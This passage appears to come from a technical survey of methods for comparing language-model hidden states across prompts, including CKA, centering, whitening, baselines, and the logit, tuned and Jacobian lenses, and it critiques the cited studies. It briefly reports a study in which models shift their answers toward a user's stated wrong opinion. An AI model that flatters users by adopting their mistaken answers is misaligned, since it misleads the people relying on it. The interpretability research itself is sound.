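Mitra and Kumar recommend replacing cosine with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of states. Let the rows of $X$ be $n$ states from one prompt and the rows of $Y$ their $n$ counterparts from the other, with each matrix's average row subtracted. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This amounts to listing the dot products between all pairs of rows in $X$, doing the same for $Y$, and taking the cosine between the two lists. CKA is 1 when the two sets have the same internal arrangement, up to rotation and overall scale, and 0 when their arrangements have nothing in common. It needs rows that correspond, and it can't compare two single last-token states, because one row minus its own average is zero.

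Mitra and Kumar applied it to tokens spelled the same way in both sentences. Length then explained about 0.5 percent of the variance for English and German, and the average CKA was 0.9997, so they conclude that the convergence between languages is real. The finding that Python acts as a hub did not hold up. In CodeLlama-7B, the relation between length ratio and Python proximity changed sign, and Python looked like an outlier instead.

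The 0.9997 score is weaker evidence of convergence than it appears. Tokens spelled the same in English and German are often names, numbers and punctuation, which a model might represent similarly even if it handled the two sentences quite differently. Mitra and Kumar's formula also leaves out the centering step, and they note that shifting all the states changes their score, so a large shared direction could push it towards 1. Holmström and colleagues found that CKA scores differed little between their models. OPT-6.7B, which was trained mostly on English, scored 0.58, and the far more multilingual Qwen3-8B scored 0.63. Across all 21 models, CKA had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with how well training in English carried over to other languages.

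Interlingual Local Overlap (ILO) gives better support for convergence. It counts how many of the five nearest neighbors of each token's state come from other languages. Holmström and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between ILO and cross-language performance, and subtracting the mean state changed ILO by only 0.003 on average. Because ILO uses individual tokens, averaging over a prompt can't distort it.

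### Subtracting the mean and rescaling

The simplest correction to cosine itself is centering, which subtracts a mean state $\mu$, estimated from many reference prompts, before computing the cosine:

$$\tilde h = h - \mu$$

Suppose the reference prompts in the Yes/No example have a mean state of (10, 0, 0). Subtracting this mean turns (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0) into (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), so their cosine falls from 0.98 to −1, which matches their opposite answers. Centering helps less with (10, 1, 0) and (−10, 1, 0), which both give "Yes". They become (0, 1, 0) and (−20, 1, 0), with a cosine of only 0.05, because they still differ in the first coordinate, which is irrelevant to the answer.

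The mean used for centering has to come from more than the two states being compared. Any two distinct states lie on exactly opposite sides of their own average, so subtracting that average always gives a cosine of −1.

The choice of reference prompts also determines what centering removes. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the mean across 5,000 nouns, computed separately for each model, layer and type of prompt. This suits a comparison between words because it removes whatever the prompt contributes to all of them. In a study of test and real-use framings, subtracting a separate mean for each framing would remove the average difference between them, which is what the study is meant to measure. Subtracting one mean taken across both framings would keep that difference.

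Centering can remove nearly all the baseline similarity. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) grouped hidden states from the small model Pythia-160m into clusters. Centering reduced the average cosine between the cluster centers from 0.362 to 0.002. But centering doesn't change how much each coordinate varies. Timkey and van Schijndel found that it helped little in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates with very high variance still dominated the cosine.

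Standardizing deals with this by also dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ over the reference prompts:

$$z_i = \frac{h_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections by how well the resulting similarities matched human ratings of word pairs. Standardizing worked best and improved the match in all but the early layers of BERT.

Standardizing gives every coordinate equal weight, so it can magnify coordinates that contain mostly noise and shrink coordinates whose large variation is meaningful. Brzozowski and Chung object that it also depends on the axes in which the model stores its states, which are arbitrary in the residual stream. This is right in principle, but in trained models the rogue dimensions lie along single coordinates, so the stored axes do have some significance.

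Whitening avoids the dependence on axes. With $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the reference states, it computes

$$z=\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\mu)$$

which gives every direction the same variance and removes correlations between coordinates. The cosines between whitened states stay the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, so whitening also solves the problem that Cain raised.

Estimating $\Sigma$ is difficult. For states with 3,840 coordinates, it has about 7.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate from fewer reference prompts than coordinates has no inverse. Whitening also amplifies the directions in which states barely vary, which may be mostly noise, and reduces the influence of the directions in which they vary most, even if those encode the meaning.

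### When the correction matters

Some sets of vectors don't need correcting. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared cosine with 18 other measures on 19 models that turn sentences into vectors, including plain language models such as Qwen2.5-7B. It tested how closely each measure's ranking of sentence pairs matched human labels in seven datasets.

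In nine of the models, one coordinate held more than 1 percent of the total variance. The best alternative beat cosine by an average of 0.055 in rank correlation on these models, compared with 0.001 on the other ten. The gain had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of variance in the largest coordinate, but only 0.69 with the average cosine of random pairs. The weaker correlation is consistent with the point that a constant offset raises every score without changing the ranking.

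A rank-based measure gave most of the gain. It replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector and computes the ordinary correlation of the ranks. The vectors (100, 3, 1, 2) and (100, 1, 3, 2) have a cosine of 0.9996, but their ranks, (4, 3, 1, 2) and (4, 1, 3, 2), have a correlation of only 0.2. The measure uses only the two vectors, so it needs no reference prompts. However, it discards the sizes of differences and gives thousands of coordinates near zero as much weight as the large ones. The result also depends on the axes in which the vectors are stored.

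Another option is to center the states and then remove the directions in which they vary most. Removing ten such directions raised cosine's rank correlation with the human labels from 0.324 to 0.417 on Parupudi's nine anisotropic models. It also cut the best alternative measure's advantage over cosine by 87 percent, while removing ten random directions cut it by 10 percent. On the other ten models, removing the top directions lowered cosine's correlation by 0.014, because those directions contained useful information.

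Variance is a poor guide to which directions matter. Holmström and colleagues found that two directions held 98 percent of the variance at some middle layers of Qwen3-8B, but a linear probe using only those two identified the language no better than chance. A probe using all the remaining directions was right at least 96 percent of the time. Keeping only the few directions with the most variance, a common way to simplify hidden states before analysis, would have discarded the information about language.

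Parupudi's labels and Timkey and van Schijndel's ratings test how well cosine scores agree with human judgments of meaning. A correction can improve this agreement without making cosine a better measure of how similarly the model handles two prompts.

### Baselines from mismatched pairs

Even a corrected score needs a baseline. Ethayarajh subtracts the average cosine of random pairs at the same layer:

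$$\text{adjusted score}=\text{average cosine of matched pairs}-\text{average cosine of random pairs}$$

Adjusting for the baseline can reverse a conclusion. At layer 8 of Phi-3-mini, Cárdenas Piepereit found an average cosine of 0.689 for pairs of synonyms, which looks high but is below the baseline of 0.805.

Random pairs are often too easy to beat, because they may differ in topic, format, length, difficulty and language all at once. Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, used a stricter baseline. They compared the last-token states of the same question in two languages with those of different questions in one language. For question $i$ in English and Chinese, and another English question $j$, the two scores at layer $k$ are

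$$\cos(h^k_{i,\mathrm{en}},h^k_{i,\mathrm{zh}})\quad\text{and}\quad\cos(h^k_{i,\mathrm{en}},h^k_{j,\mathrm{en}})$$

The control pair shares its language and usually its format, so surface resemblance raises the control score and makes the test harder to pass. Shao and colleagues averaged similarity scores over 1,000 random draws in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, using five languages and four sets of reasoning questions. Similarity between versions of the same question in different languages rose to a plateau in the middle layers and fell near the end, while similarity between different questions in one language fell and then rose. A general change in anisotropy would move both scores in the same direction, so the opposite trends are good evidence that the middle layers encode the question more than the language. A third comparison, between different questions in different languages,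 would help show how much a shared language alone adds to the score.

The spread of the baseline matters as well as its average. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares what one layer of a Llama model adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds, and treats a cosine below −0.1 as a sign that the second layer is undoing what the first added. To check this threshold, the researchers computed the same cosine with the two layers' contributions taken from different tokens. The average was −0.004 and the standard deviation was 0.033, which puts −0.1 about three standard deviations below the average. Cosines between random directions in 4,096 dimensions would have a standard deviation of only 0.016, which would put −0.1 more than six standard deviations below the average.

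## Comparing the answers the logit lens reads at each layer

Cosine similarity counts every direction in a hidden state, whether or not it affects the answer. The logit lens keeps only what the model's own output step can turn into a next-token prediction. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, a blog post about GPT-2, took that output step, which normally acts on the last hidden state, and applied it to the states of earlier layers:

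$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as if the model had stopped after layer $\ell$. When GPT-2 read "We train GPT-3, an aut", the most probable continuation was "oreceptor" at earlier layers and "oregressive" at later ones. The first few layers often gave nonsense, the next ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and by the middle layers the model's final answer was usually among the most probable tokens.

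The logit lens may not give readable results. nostalgebraist points out that a network could rotate its states differently at every layer and still compute the same outputs, in which case the lens would produce gibberish. This is less likely in transformers because each layer adds to the existing state, which favors keeping the same coordinates throughout, and because a common training penalty on large weights favors many small changes over one big one. The lens still misses information that the unembedding can't extract, and it works badly on some models.

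### Two prompts through the same lens

To compare two prompts, a researcher runs both through the model, applies the lens to the last token's state after every layer, and records the most probable token each time. Repeating this over a set of matched pairs gives a disagreement rate for each layer, the share of pairs whose most probable tokens differ.

Two finer measures use the probabilities themselves. KL divergence compares the whole distributions:

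$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^A_\ell \,\|\, p^B_\ell)=\sum_t p^A_\ell(t)\,\log\frac{p^A_\ell(t)}{p^B_\ell(t)}$$

The answer gap uses only two named answers, $y$ and $z$. The researcher computes it for each prompt and compares the two values:

$$g_\ell=\log p_\ell(y)-\log p_\ell(z)$$

Suppose the lens gives these probabilities at some middle layer.

| Token | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.6 | 0.6 |
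| "Yes" | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| "No" | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Both prompts have the same top token, "the". If the question allows only "Yes" and "No", the researcher can drop every other token and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Prompt A then gives "Yes" 75 percent and prompt B gives "No" 75 percent, so their top tokens differ, and the KL divergence rises from 0.22 to 0.55. The answer gap is 1.1 for A and −1.1 for B with or without the restriction, because rescaling doesn't change the ratio between the two answers' probabilities.

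Restricting the readout to the allowed answers matters most in the middle layers. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, asked three models whether news articles were real or fake, with A and B as the allowed answers. The top token in the middle layers was often an ordinary word, so accuracy over the full vocabulary was near zero until about layer 22 of 32, compared with 50 percent for random guessing between A and B. At the final layer, the choice of readout made little difference to their main results. LLaMA-3-8B classified 87 percent of one benchmark's original articles correctly, but only 37 percent after the most damaging style rewrite.

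A restricted readout has the opposite weakness, because it always returns one of the allowed answers, even at a layer where the state contains no information about the question. At such a layer, "A" may score higher than "B" only because it is the more common token. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) correct for this in tasks with two possible answers by comparing each label's probability with that label's median over the dataset.

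KL divergence has a different problem: it grows as predictions become more confident. If two tokens have logits (1, 0) on one prompt and (0, 1) on the other, the KL divergence is 0.46. Doubling all the logits raises it to 1.52, although the higher-scoring token for each prompt hasn't changed and the cosine between the logit vectors is still 0. Lens readings usually sharpen with depth, so KL divergence tends to rise towards the last layers even if the two prompts' token rankings diverged much earlier. It also depends on which prompt comes first. Some researchers instead use Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages each distribution's KL divergence from the midpoint of the two. It is symmetric and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

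The choice of measure can move the apparent point of divergence by several layers. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a wrong opinion from the user, such as "I believe the right answer is B". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a score restricted to the four answer letters shifted towards the user's answer at about layer 19, but KL divergence over the full vocabulary peaked at about layer 23. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a shift in preference followed by a deeper change in the representation. However, the measures alone could produce the same lag, because the restricted score stretches the four logits so that the highest is always 1 and the lowest always 0. This makes even tiny early preferences visible, while KL divergence stays small until the predictions are confident.

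Another way to deal with generic tokens such as "the" is to subtract one prompt's hidden state from the other's before applying the unembedding. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) uses this to find the tokens that separate two closely matched prompts. But in five networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the same distinction appeared as almost entirely different tokens, with an average overlap of 0.08 between the top-ten lists.

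At the last layer, the lens is the model's own output step, so comparing lens readings there is the same as comparing the model's outputs for the two prompts. Only the earlier layers add information about how the model reached those outputs. The last layer is useful for checking the code, since the lens should reproduce the model's output exactly. Rana (2026) runs this check on every prompt in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, after a first version of the paper mistakenly applied the final normalization twice.

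### The layer where the answers part

The layer of first lasting divergence is the earliest layer from which the two prompts' top answers differ at every layer through the last. If the final answers are the same, there is no such layer. Suppose the top answers over five layers are No, Yes, Yes, Yes, Yes for prompt A and Yes, Yes, No, No, No for prompt B. The answers first differ at layer 1, but the first lasting divergence is at layer 3. Requiring the difference to last excludes chance differences in early layers, where the readings are often noise.

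When the data is noisy, locating the divergence for a whole group of prompts can work better. Halawi and colleagues compared prompts whose worked examples were correctly labeled with prompts whose examples were systematically mislabeled. They defined the divergence point as the layer where the accuracy gap between the two groups first reached half its final size. In the 28-layer model GPT-J, this point fell between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of their classification datasets.

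They also tested whether the later layers caused the drop in accuracy after examples with wrong labels. Zeroing GPT-J's attention heads after layer 16, while leaving the MLPs in place, raised average accuracy after these examples from 37.4 to 47.6 percent. With correct examples, accuracy fell only from 65.5 to 64.5 percent. This is much better evidence than the lens curves alone that the wrong labels take effect in the later layers.

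*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) tracks two specific answers in the same way. It gave Gemma-2 9B sixteen examples of either ordinary addition or addition with every sum one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3, followed by a new sum to complete, such as 3 + 3. The lens curves for the answers 6 and 7 were similar across the two kinds of prompt until about layer 25, then diverged. This fits the idea that the model adds the numbers normally on both kinds of prompt, then adds the extra 1 when the examples call for it.

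The layer where two prompts' answers diverge needs to be compared with a baseline, because prompts that differ trivially will also diverge at some layer. The minimum baseline is the difference between two runs of the same prompt. Rana found that running one prompt in different batches, at the reduced numerical precision common for large models, changed next-token probabilities by a median of 0.003 and in one case by 0.18. A more demanding baseline uses pairs of prompts that differ by the same kind of edit as the pair being tested but lead to the same final answer.

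The lens readings for two prompts may also diverge later than the layer where the difference begins. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. The model answered correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in another, and the lens readings diverged at layer 25 of 32. But copying the attention output from the successful run into the failing one corrected the answer only when done at layer 10. This evidence is thin, because the 1,000 repetitions used no random sampling and so amount to little more than one observation, and the fix worked on only one of the two decimal pairs that produced the error. Still, the lens can show a difference only once the unembedding maps it to a different next token, which may be many layers after it arose.

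### Paraphrases that change a correct answer

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) provide the more demanding kind of baseline. They made one harmless edit to each of 677 school mathematics problems, either replacing the characters' names or changing how numbers were written, as in "$5" and "5 dollars". Each model solved the original but failed the edited version in 29 to 45 percent of cases. The researchers then found the earliest layer at which the lens's top tokens differed between the two versions, even if they matched again at later layers.

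| Model | Layers | First divergence, newly wrong | First divergence, all other pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 9.1 | 11.6 | 0.579 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 13.0 | 14.7 | 0.540 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 17.2 | 19.5 | 0.605 |

Both groups of pairs diverged, but the pairs that went wrong did so about two layers earlier on average. Without the other pairs for comparison, a researcher might have concluded that the error starts at layer 13 in Llama. Judging by the AUROC values, where 0.5 is chance, the layer at which a single pair diverges is a weak predictor of whether that pair goes wrong.

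Han and colleagues did somewhat better in two of the three models by counting how often the Jensen–Shannon divergence grew from one layer to the next. The AUROC for this measure was 0.679 in Mistral and 0.593 in Llama, but only 0.560 in Qwen. In Mistral, the average divergence of newly wrong pairs was about 1.7 times that of stable pairs at layer 4 and 9.9 times at the final layer. The ratio at layer 4 is more informative, because the pairs were grouped by whether the answer went wrong, which partly explains the large ratio at the final layer. Their analysis also covers only the position of the answer, and an error in a multi-step solution may begin much earlier in the text.

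In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause wrong answers. On a set of simple factual questions that Qwen2.5-3B had answered correctly, a single paraphrase caused an error 40 percent of the time, and at least one of five paraphrases caused an error for 87 percent of the questions. For GPT-5, the figures were 10 percent with one paraphrase and 26 percent with five.

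For a few of these failures, Yu and colleagues plotted the answer gap between the first token of the correct answer and the first token of the wrong one. With the original question, the gap increasingly favored the correct answer in the late layers, while with the paraphrase it moved towards the wrong one. In one example the correct answer was "Greek", and two paraphrases led to "English" and "film". The cases were chosen because the answer changed, so the gap had to end up different, but it is interesting that the difference appeared late. "Film" also answers a different sort of question from "Greek", so the paraphrase may have changed how the model interpreted the question. The gap between two answer tokens can't distinguish this from a failure to recall the fact.

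### An instruction whose effect appears in the last six layers

Rana's study of forbidden words has more cases and better controls. It used 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is", and ran each through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with and without an instruction not to use that word. With the instruction, the model still used the word in 5 percent of samples when it had been unlikely to say it without the instruction, and in 44 percent when it had been very likely to.

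The logit lens gave the probability of the forbidden word's first token at each of the model's 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. With or without the instruction, this probability was close to zero up to layer 21. The difference appeared only in layers 22 to 27. For prompts where the word had been very likely, the final probabilities were as follows:

| Outcome with the instruction | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
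|---|---|---|
| Obeyed | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Disobeyed | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The two groups are nearly identical without the instruction, so the word was not simply more likely from the start in the cases that failed. Part of the gap with the instruction follows from how Rana defined failure, since a model can't produce a word it has made very improbable. But the definition doesn't explain how the probability changed across layers. The forbidden word's probability rose until about layer 25 and then fell when the model obeyed, but kept rising when it disobeyed.

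Rana then tested the late layers with activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the state from another. For 250 prompts, Rana replaced the state at the answer position with the one from the run without the instruction, one layer at a time. Patching any layer up to layer 17 changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01. Patching layer 27 raised the probability by 0.38 on average in the cases where the model had followed the instruction, because it removed the instruction's effect.

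When the model had disobeyed, the same replacement lowered the probability by as much as 0.15. In some of these cases, the instruction had made the word more likely, probably by mentioning it.

The model may still be processing the instruction during the first 17 layers. The words "Do not use" are at earlier token positions, and the model could process them there and move the result to the answer position later. Neither the lens nor the patching covered those earlier positions. Agreement between two prompts at an early layer therefore means only that the difference isn't yet readable, or isn't yet present, at the position the researcher chose.

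### Ambiguous words

Cosine similarity and lens disagreement can move in opposite directions. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, measured both for words with two senses, such as "bank" for the side of a river and the place that holds money. They tested three models, with 117 million to 32 billion parameters, each on 156 to 167 pairs of sentences for words with unrelated meanings and 86 to 94 pairs for words whose meaning has broadened, such as "mouse" for the animal and the computer device.

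At every layer, Scott and colleagues computed the cosine distance between the two hidden states and the KL divergence between the two lens readings. On a separate set of 66 to 86 pairs per model, all with unrelated meanings, they also swapped the two states and counted how many of the ten most probable next tokens then matched the sentence the state came from. The table gives the results for unrelated meanings. Its distances are means for GPT-2 and medians for the other two models. Words with broadened meanings gave similar results.

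| Model | Measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Cosine distance | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| | Top-ten match after swap | 34% | 77–79% | 96–97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Cosine distance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| | Top-ten match after swap | 28–34% | 73–78% | 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Cosine distance | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| | Top-ten match after swap | 23–24% | 66–69% | 95% |

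In all three models, the states moved apart in the middle layers and then partly back together, while the KL divergence kept rising. In GPT-2, the mean divergence went from 2.08 to 10.70 to 16.45. Some values in Llama became infinite in the last layers, so the researchers compared ranks for the two larger models, and these also rose throughout. A researcher who looked only at cosines would conclude that Qwen treats the two senses more alike in its late layers than in its middle ones, even though its predictions differ most in the late layers.

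Scott and colleagues argue that the late states still distinguish the senses, but in a form that cosine similarity doesn't detect well. This is consistent with the margin condition for final states, where a small difference in the right direction can change the answer. The swaps support their argument less than the 95 percent figure suggests, because the prediction at a position depends only on the final state at that position, so a swap at the last layer always transfers the whole prediction. Swaps at the middle layers are more informative, because the remaining layers could have overridden the swapped state and mostly didn't.

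The study can't show how often two senses of a word lead to different predictions, because it only used pairs whose predictions already differed. Pairs in the lens experiment needed a KL divergence above 0.5 between their next-token predictions. Pairs in the swap experiment needed a divergence above 1.0 and an overlap below 40 percent between their top ten tokens. The authors also set the boundaries between early, middle and late layers after looking at their first lens results.

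The states may move back towards each other for reasons that have little to do with meaning. As a control, Scott and colleagues measured the distance in Llama between the states of the same word in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". This distance was 0.113 in early layers, 0.223 in middle layers and 0.190 in late ones, so it also rose and then fell. Subtracting it from the distances for ambiguous words leaves 0.37, 0.32 and 0.29, a steady decline.

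The KL values look too high. A mean of 16.45 implies that the tokens GPT-2 predicts after a word in one sentence are typically about 14 million times less probable after the same word in the other. Scott and colleagues describe the lens as multiplication by the unembedding and don't mention the final normalization. Hidden states usually grow with depth, so if they left it out, the late layers would put far too much probability on a few tokens, which would inflate the divergence.

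The sentence pairs have a more basic problem. One pair that passed selection for all three models is "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". In these models, the hidden state at each word depends only on that word and the ones before it, so the state at "pen" is the same in both sentences, and so is the prediction that follows it. The pair could have passed only if the selection compared predictions at a later position. If the hidden states came from the word "pen", as the paper describes, such pairs have a cosine distance of zero at every layer. If they came from a later position, the study wasn't comparing one word in two senses. Either way, the exact shape of the curves is unreliable, though it remains true that late states can be fairly close in angle and still give different predictions.

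### Chinese text read through English

When the two prompts are in different languages, their top tokens can differ even if the answers mean the same thing. Wendler and colleagues found that when Llama-2 did simple word tasks in languages other than English, such as translating or repeating a word, its middle-layer states were closer to English tokens than to tokens of the output language. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this also held for ordinary text. They gave Llama-3, which was trained mostly on English, 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia and compared the lens probability of the next Chinese token with that of its English translation at each layer. Neither was above chance in the early layers. The English token was more probable from layer 17 to layer 31, and the Chinese token was more probable after that.

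The dominant language depended on the training data. In Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, English text produced middle-layer readings closer to Chinese. Wu and colleagues interpret the middle layers as a shared space for meaning, where the words the logit lens reads tend to be in the model's main training language.

A simple disagreement rate is misleading when the two prompts are translations of each other. For example, the logit lens might give "write" at layer 25 for both an English prompt and its Chinese translation, then at the last layer give "write" for the English prompt and the Chinese word for "write" for the translation. This would count as a late divergence, although only the language of the answer has changed. Researchers have to treat translations of a token as the same answer, or add their probabilities, before comparing the prompts.

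Wu and colleagues also compared the hidden states directly, using 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations. They measured the cosine similarity between each sentence and its translation, then subtracted the average similarity of sentences that didn't match. Translations were more similar than this baseline, most clearly in the middle layers, and this was also true in BLOOM, a model trained on a more balanced mix of languages. But the logit lens showed no dominant language in BLOOM's middle layers, where the closest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. Two translations can therefore have similar hidden states at a layer where the lens gives no intelligible output for either.

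## Where the logit lens misreads a state

According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the logit lens assumes that a concept already lies along the direction it will have at the output. When this is false, the lens can give two prompts different readings even though the model holds the same content for both, or the same reading even though the content differs.

The Yes/No model illustrates both errors. Its unembedding vectors are (0, 2, 0) for "Yes" and (0, −2, 0) for "No". Suppose that at a middle layer the third coordinate encodes the model's answer and the second encodes something irrelevant, such as whether the prompt ends in a question mark. A later layer overwrites the second coordinate with the third. Ignoring normalization, the readings are as follows.

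| Middle-layer states | Logit lens at that layer | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1) | "Yes" at 50% for both | "Yes" at 98%, "No" at 98% |
| (10, 1, 1) and (10, −1, 1) | "Yes" at 98%, "No" at 98% | "Yes" at 98% for both |

The lens gives matching readings for the first pair, even though the two states encode opposite answers. In the second pair, both states encode the same answer, and the readings differ only because of the punctuation.

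### Drift between layers

The model's real output depends on the intermediate state plus everything that later layers add to it:

$$\text{logits}=W\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell+\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}(a_k+m_k)\Big)$$

The logit lens sets the sum of the later layers' outputs to zero. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this misreads the state if the later layers add much the same large vector on every prompt. The model's prediction can depend on that vector, but the lens leaves it out.

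The coordinates also change with depth. For each layer of Pythia-12B, Belrose and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how strongly the states vary in each direction. The further apart two layers were, the less similar their matrices were. The last layer, whose coordinates the lens uses, often differed sharply from the layers just before it.

This problem is worse in some models than in others. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers. At such a layer, two prompts that both end in a colon would get the same top token regardless of their content, and two paraphrases that end in different words would get different top tokens.

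Even where its readings look sensible, the logit lens is biased toward some tokens. Belrose and colleagues measured this by averaging each token's lens probability over a large body of text and comparing that average with the token's average probability in the model's real output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the divergence between the outputs of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and a 12-billion-parameter one was only 0.0068 bits. The bias is the same for every prompt, so it tends to make any two prompts look more alike.

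The logit lens can also show the same generic words for two prompts that the model represents differently. Tuomi gave the small model Phi-2 the prompts "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". Phi-2 continued the first with "too spicy for the child" and the second with "shivering in the snow", but in the middle layers the lens showed the same common words for both, such as "not", "made" and "more".

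One way to avoid this problem is to track chosen words instead of the top token. *Silent Dissent* (2026) records the best rank that any content word of a name reaches in the whole vocabulary, and discards tokens that two of the names being compared share. This method can detect a concept even when a dozen filler words rank above it.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed correcting each layer separately, with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$:

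$$p_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the state to the last layer's coordinates, and the constant $b_\ell$ approximates what later layers add on average. Both are trained on ordinary text to minimize the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's, while the model's own weights stay fixed. This tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens and had much less bias.

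But training rewards the tuned lens for predicting what the model has yet to compute. If an early state indicates that the answer will be a color, the lens can score well by predicting the most likely color, even if the model hasn't yet computed which one is right. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to get from Mars to "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 percent of the way through the network, and the other lenses still showed "Mars" well after that point.

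In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, removing the constant $b_\ell$ from the tuned lens made its readings almost identical to the logit lens's. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage there therefore came from a vector that is the same for every prompt. Such a vector can make two prompts' readings more plausible and more similar without adding any information about either prompt.

### The Jacobian lens

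The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, comes from the same work, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. It uses the model's own response to small changes instead of training a predictor. If the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes slightly, the final state at a position $t'$ changes too, and the Jacobian matrix $\partial h_{L,t'}/\partial h_{\ell,t}$ gives the size and direction of that change. The lens averages this matrix over many texts, over positions $t$, and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

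$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad p_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens is the J-lens with $J_\ell$ replaced by the identity matrix. In the Yes/No example, $J_\ell$ moves the third coordinate into the second, as the later layer does, so the J-lens reads all four states correctly.

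Averaging the Jacobian over many texts removes effects that are specific to one prompt. If a prompt asks for the opposite of a word, for example, pushing the state towards "small" may make the model more likely to say "large", and the Jacobian for that prompt would include this effect. Few ordinary texts ask for opposites, so the effect mostly disappears from the average. The average keeps the more general tendency of a "small" direction to make the model say "small", now or later. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, although ten texts were enough to beat the other two lenses in their tests.

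Those tests used six sets of prompts, each requiring a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens ranked these concepts highest in all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and word associations, and larger for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, rhyming and misspelled words. Neither lens gave readable results in the first third of the network. The J-lens helped most between about 38 and 58 percent of the network's depth, and after that the two lenses' results gradually converged.

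The gap was smaller in Minerva-7B, an open model. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) counts prompts where a lens finds a token that the model suppresses in its answer. In layers 61 to 94 percent of the way through the network, the J-lens found such a token in 25 prompts and the logit lens in 21. The lenses differed more at one position in a question about the *Mona Lisa*, where the J-lens already showed the names of rival painters at a layer 16 percent of the way through, while the logit lens showed nothing relevant.

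Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, explain what the average Jacobian approximates. Let $y$ be the average of the final states at the present and later positions. If hidden states had a Gaussian distribution, then

$$J_\ell=\mathrm{Cov}(y,h_\ell)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h_\ell)^{-1}$$

which is the matrix that ordinary linear regression would use to predict $y$ from $h_\ell$. Real states aren't Gaussian, and the remaining layers aren't linear. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from both sources grew with distance from the output. The J-lens is therefore least accurate in the early layers, where the logit lens most needs correcting.

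### A failed replication on GPT-2

An attempt to reproduce the J-lens's advantage on GPT-2 failed. The test used 60 new prompts and compared how highly the two lenses ranked GPT-2's most probable next token at each layer. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, with the lenses one rank apart at the remaining layer. In the early layers of the small model, the J-lens typically ranked the token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1 and 43.

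Averaging over 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved the J-lens's typical early-layer rank from about 8,300 to about 400, but the J-lens still did worse at every layer. The improvement is consistent with the very large states that many transformers have at the first token.

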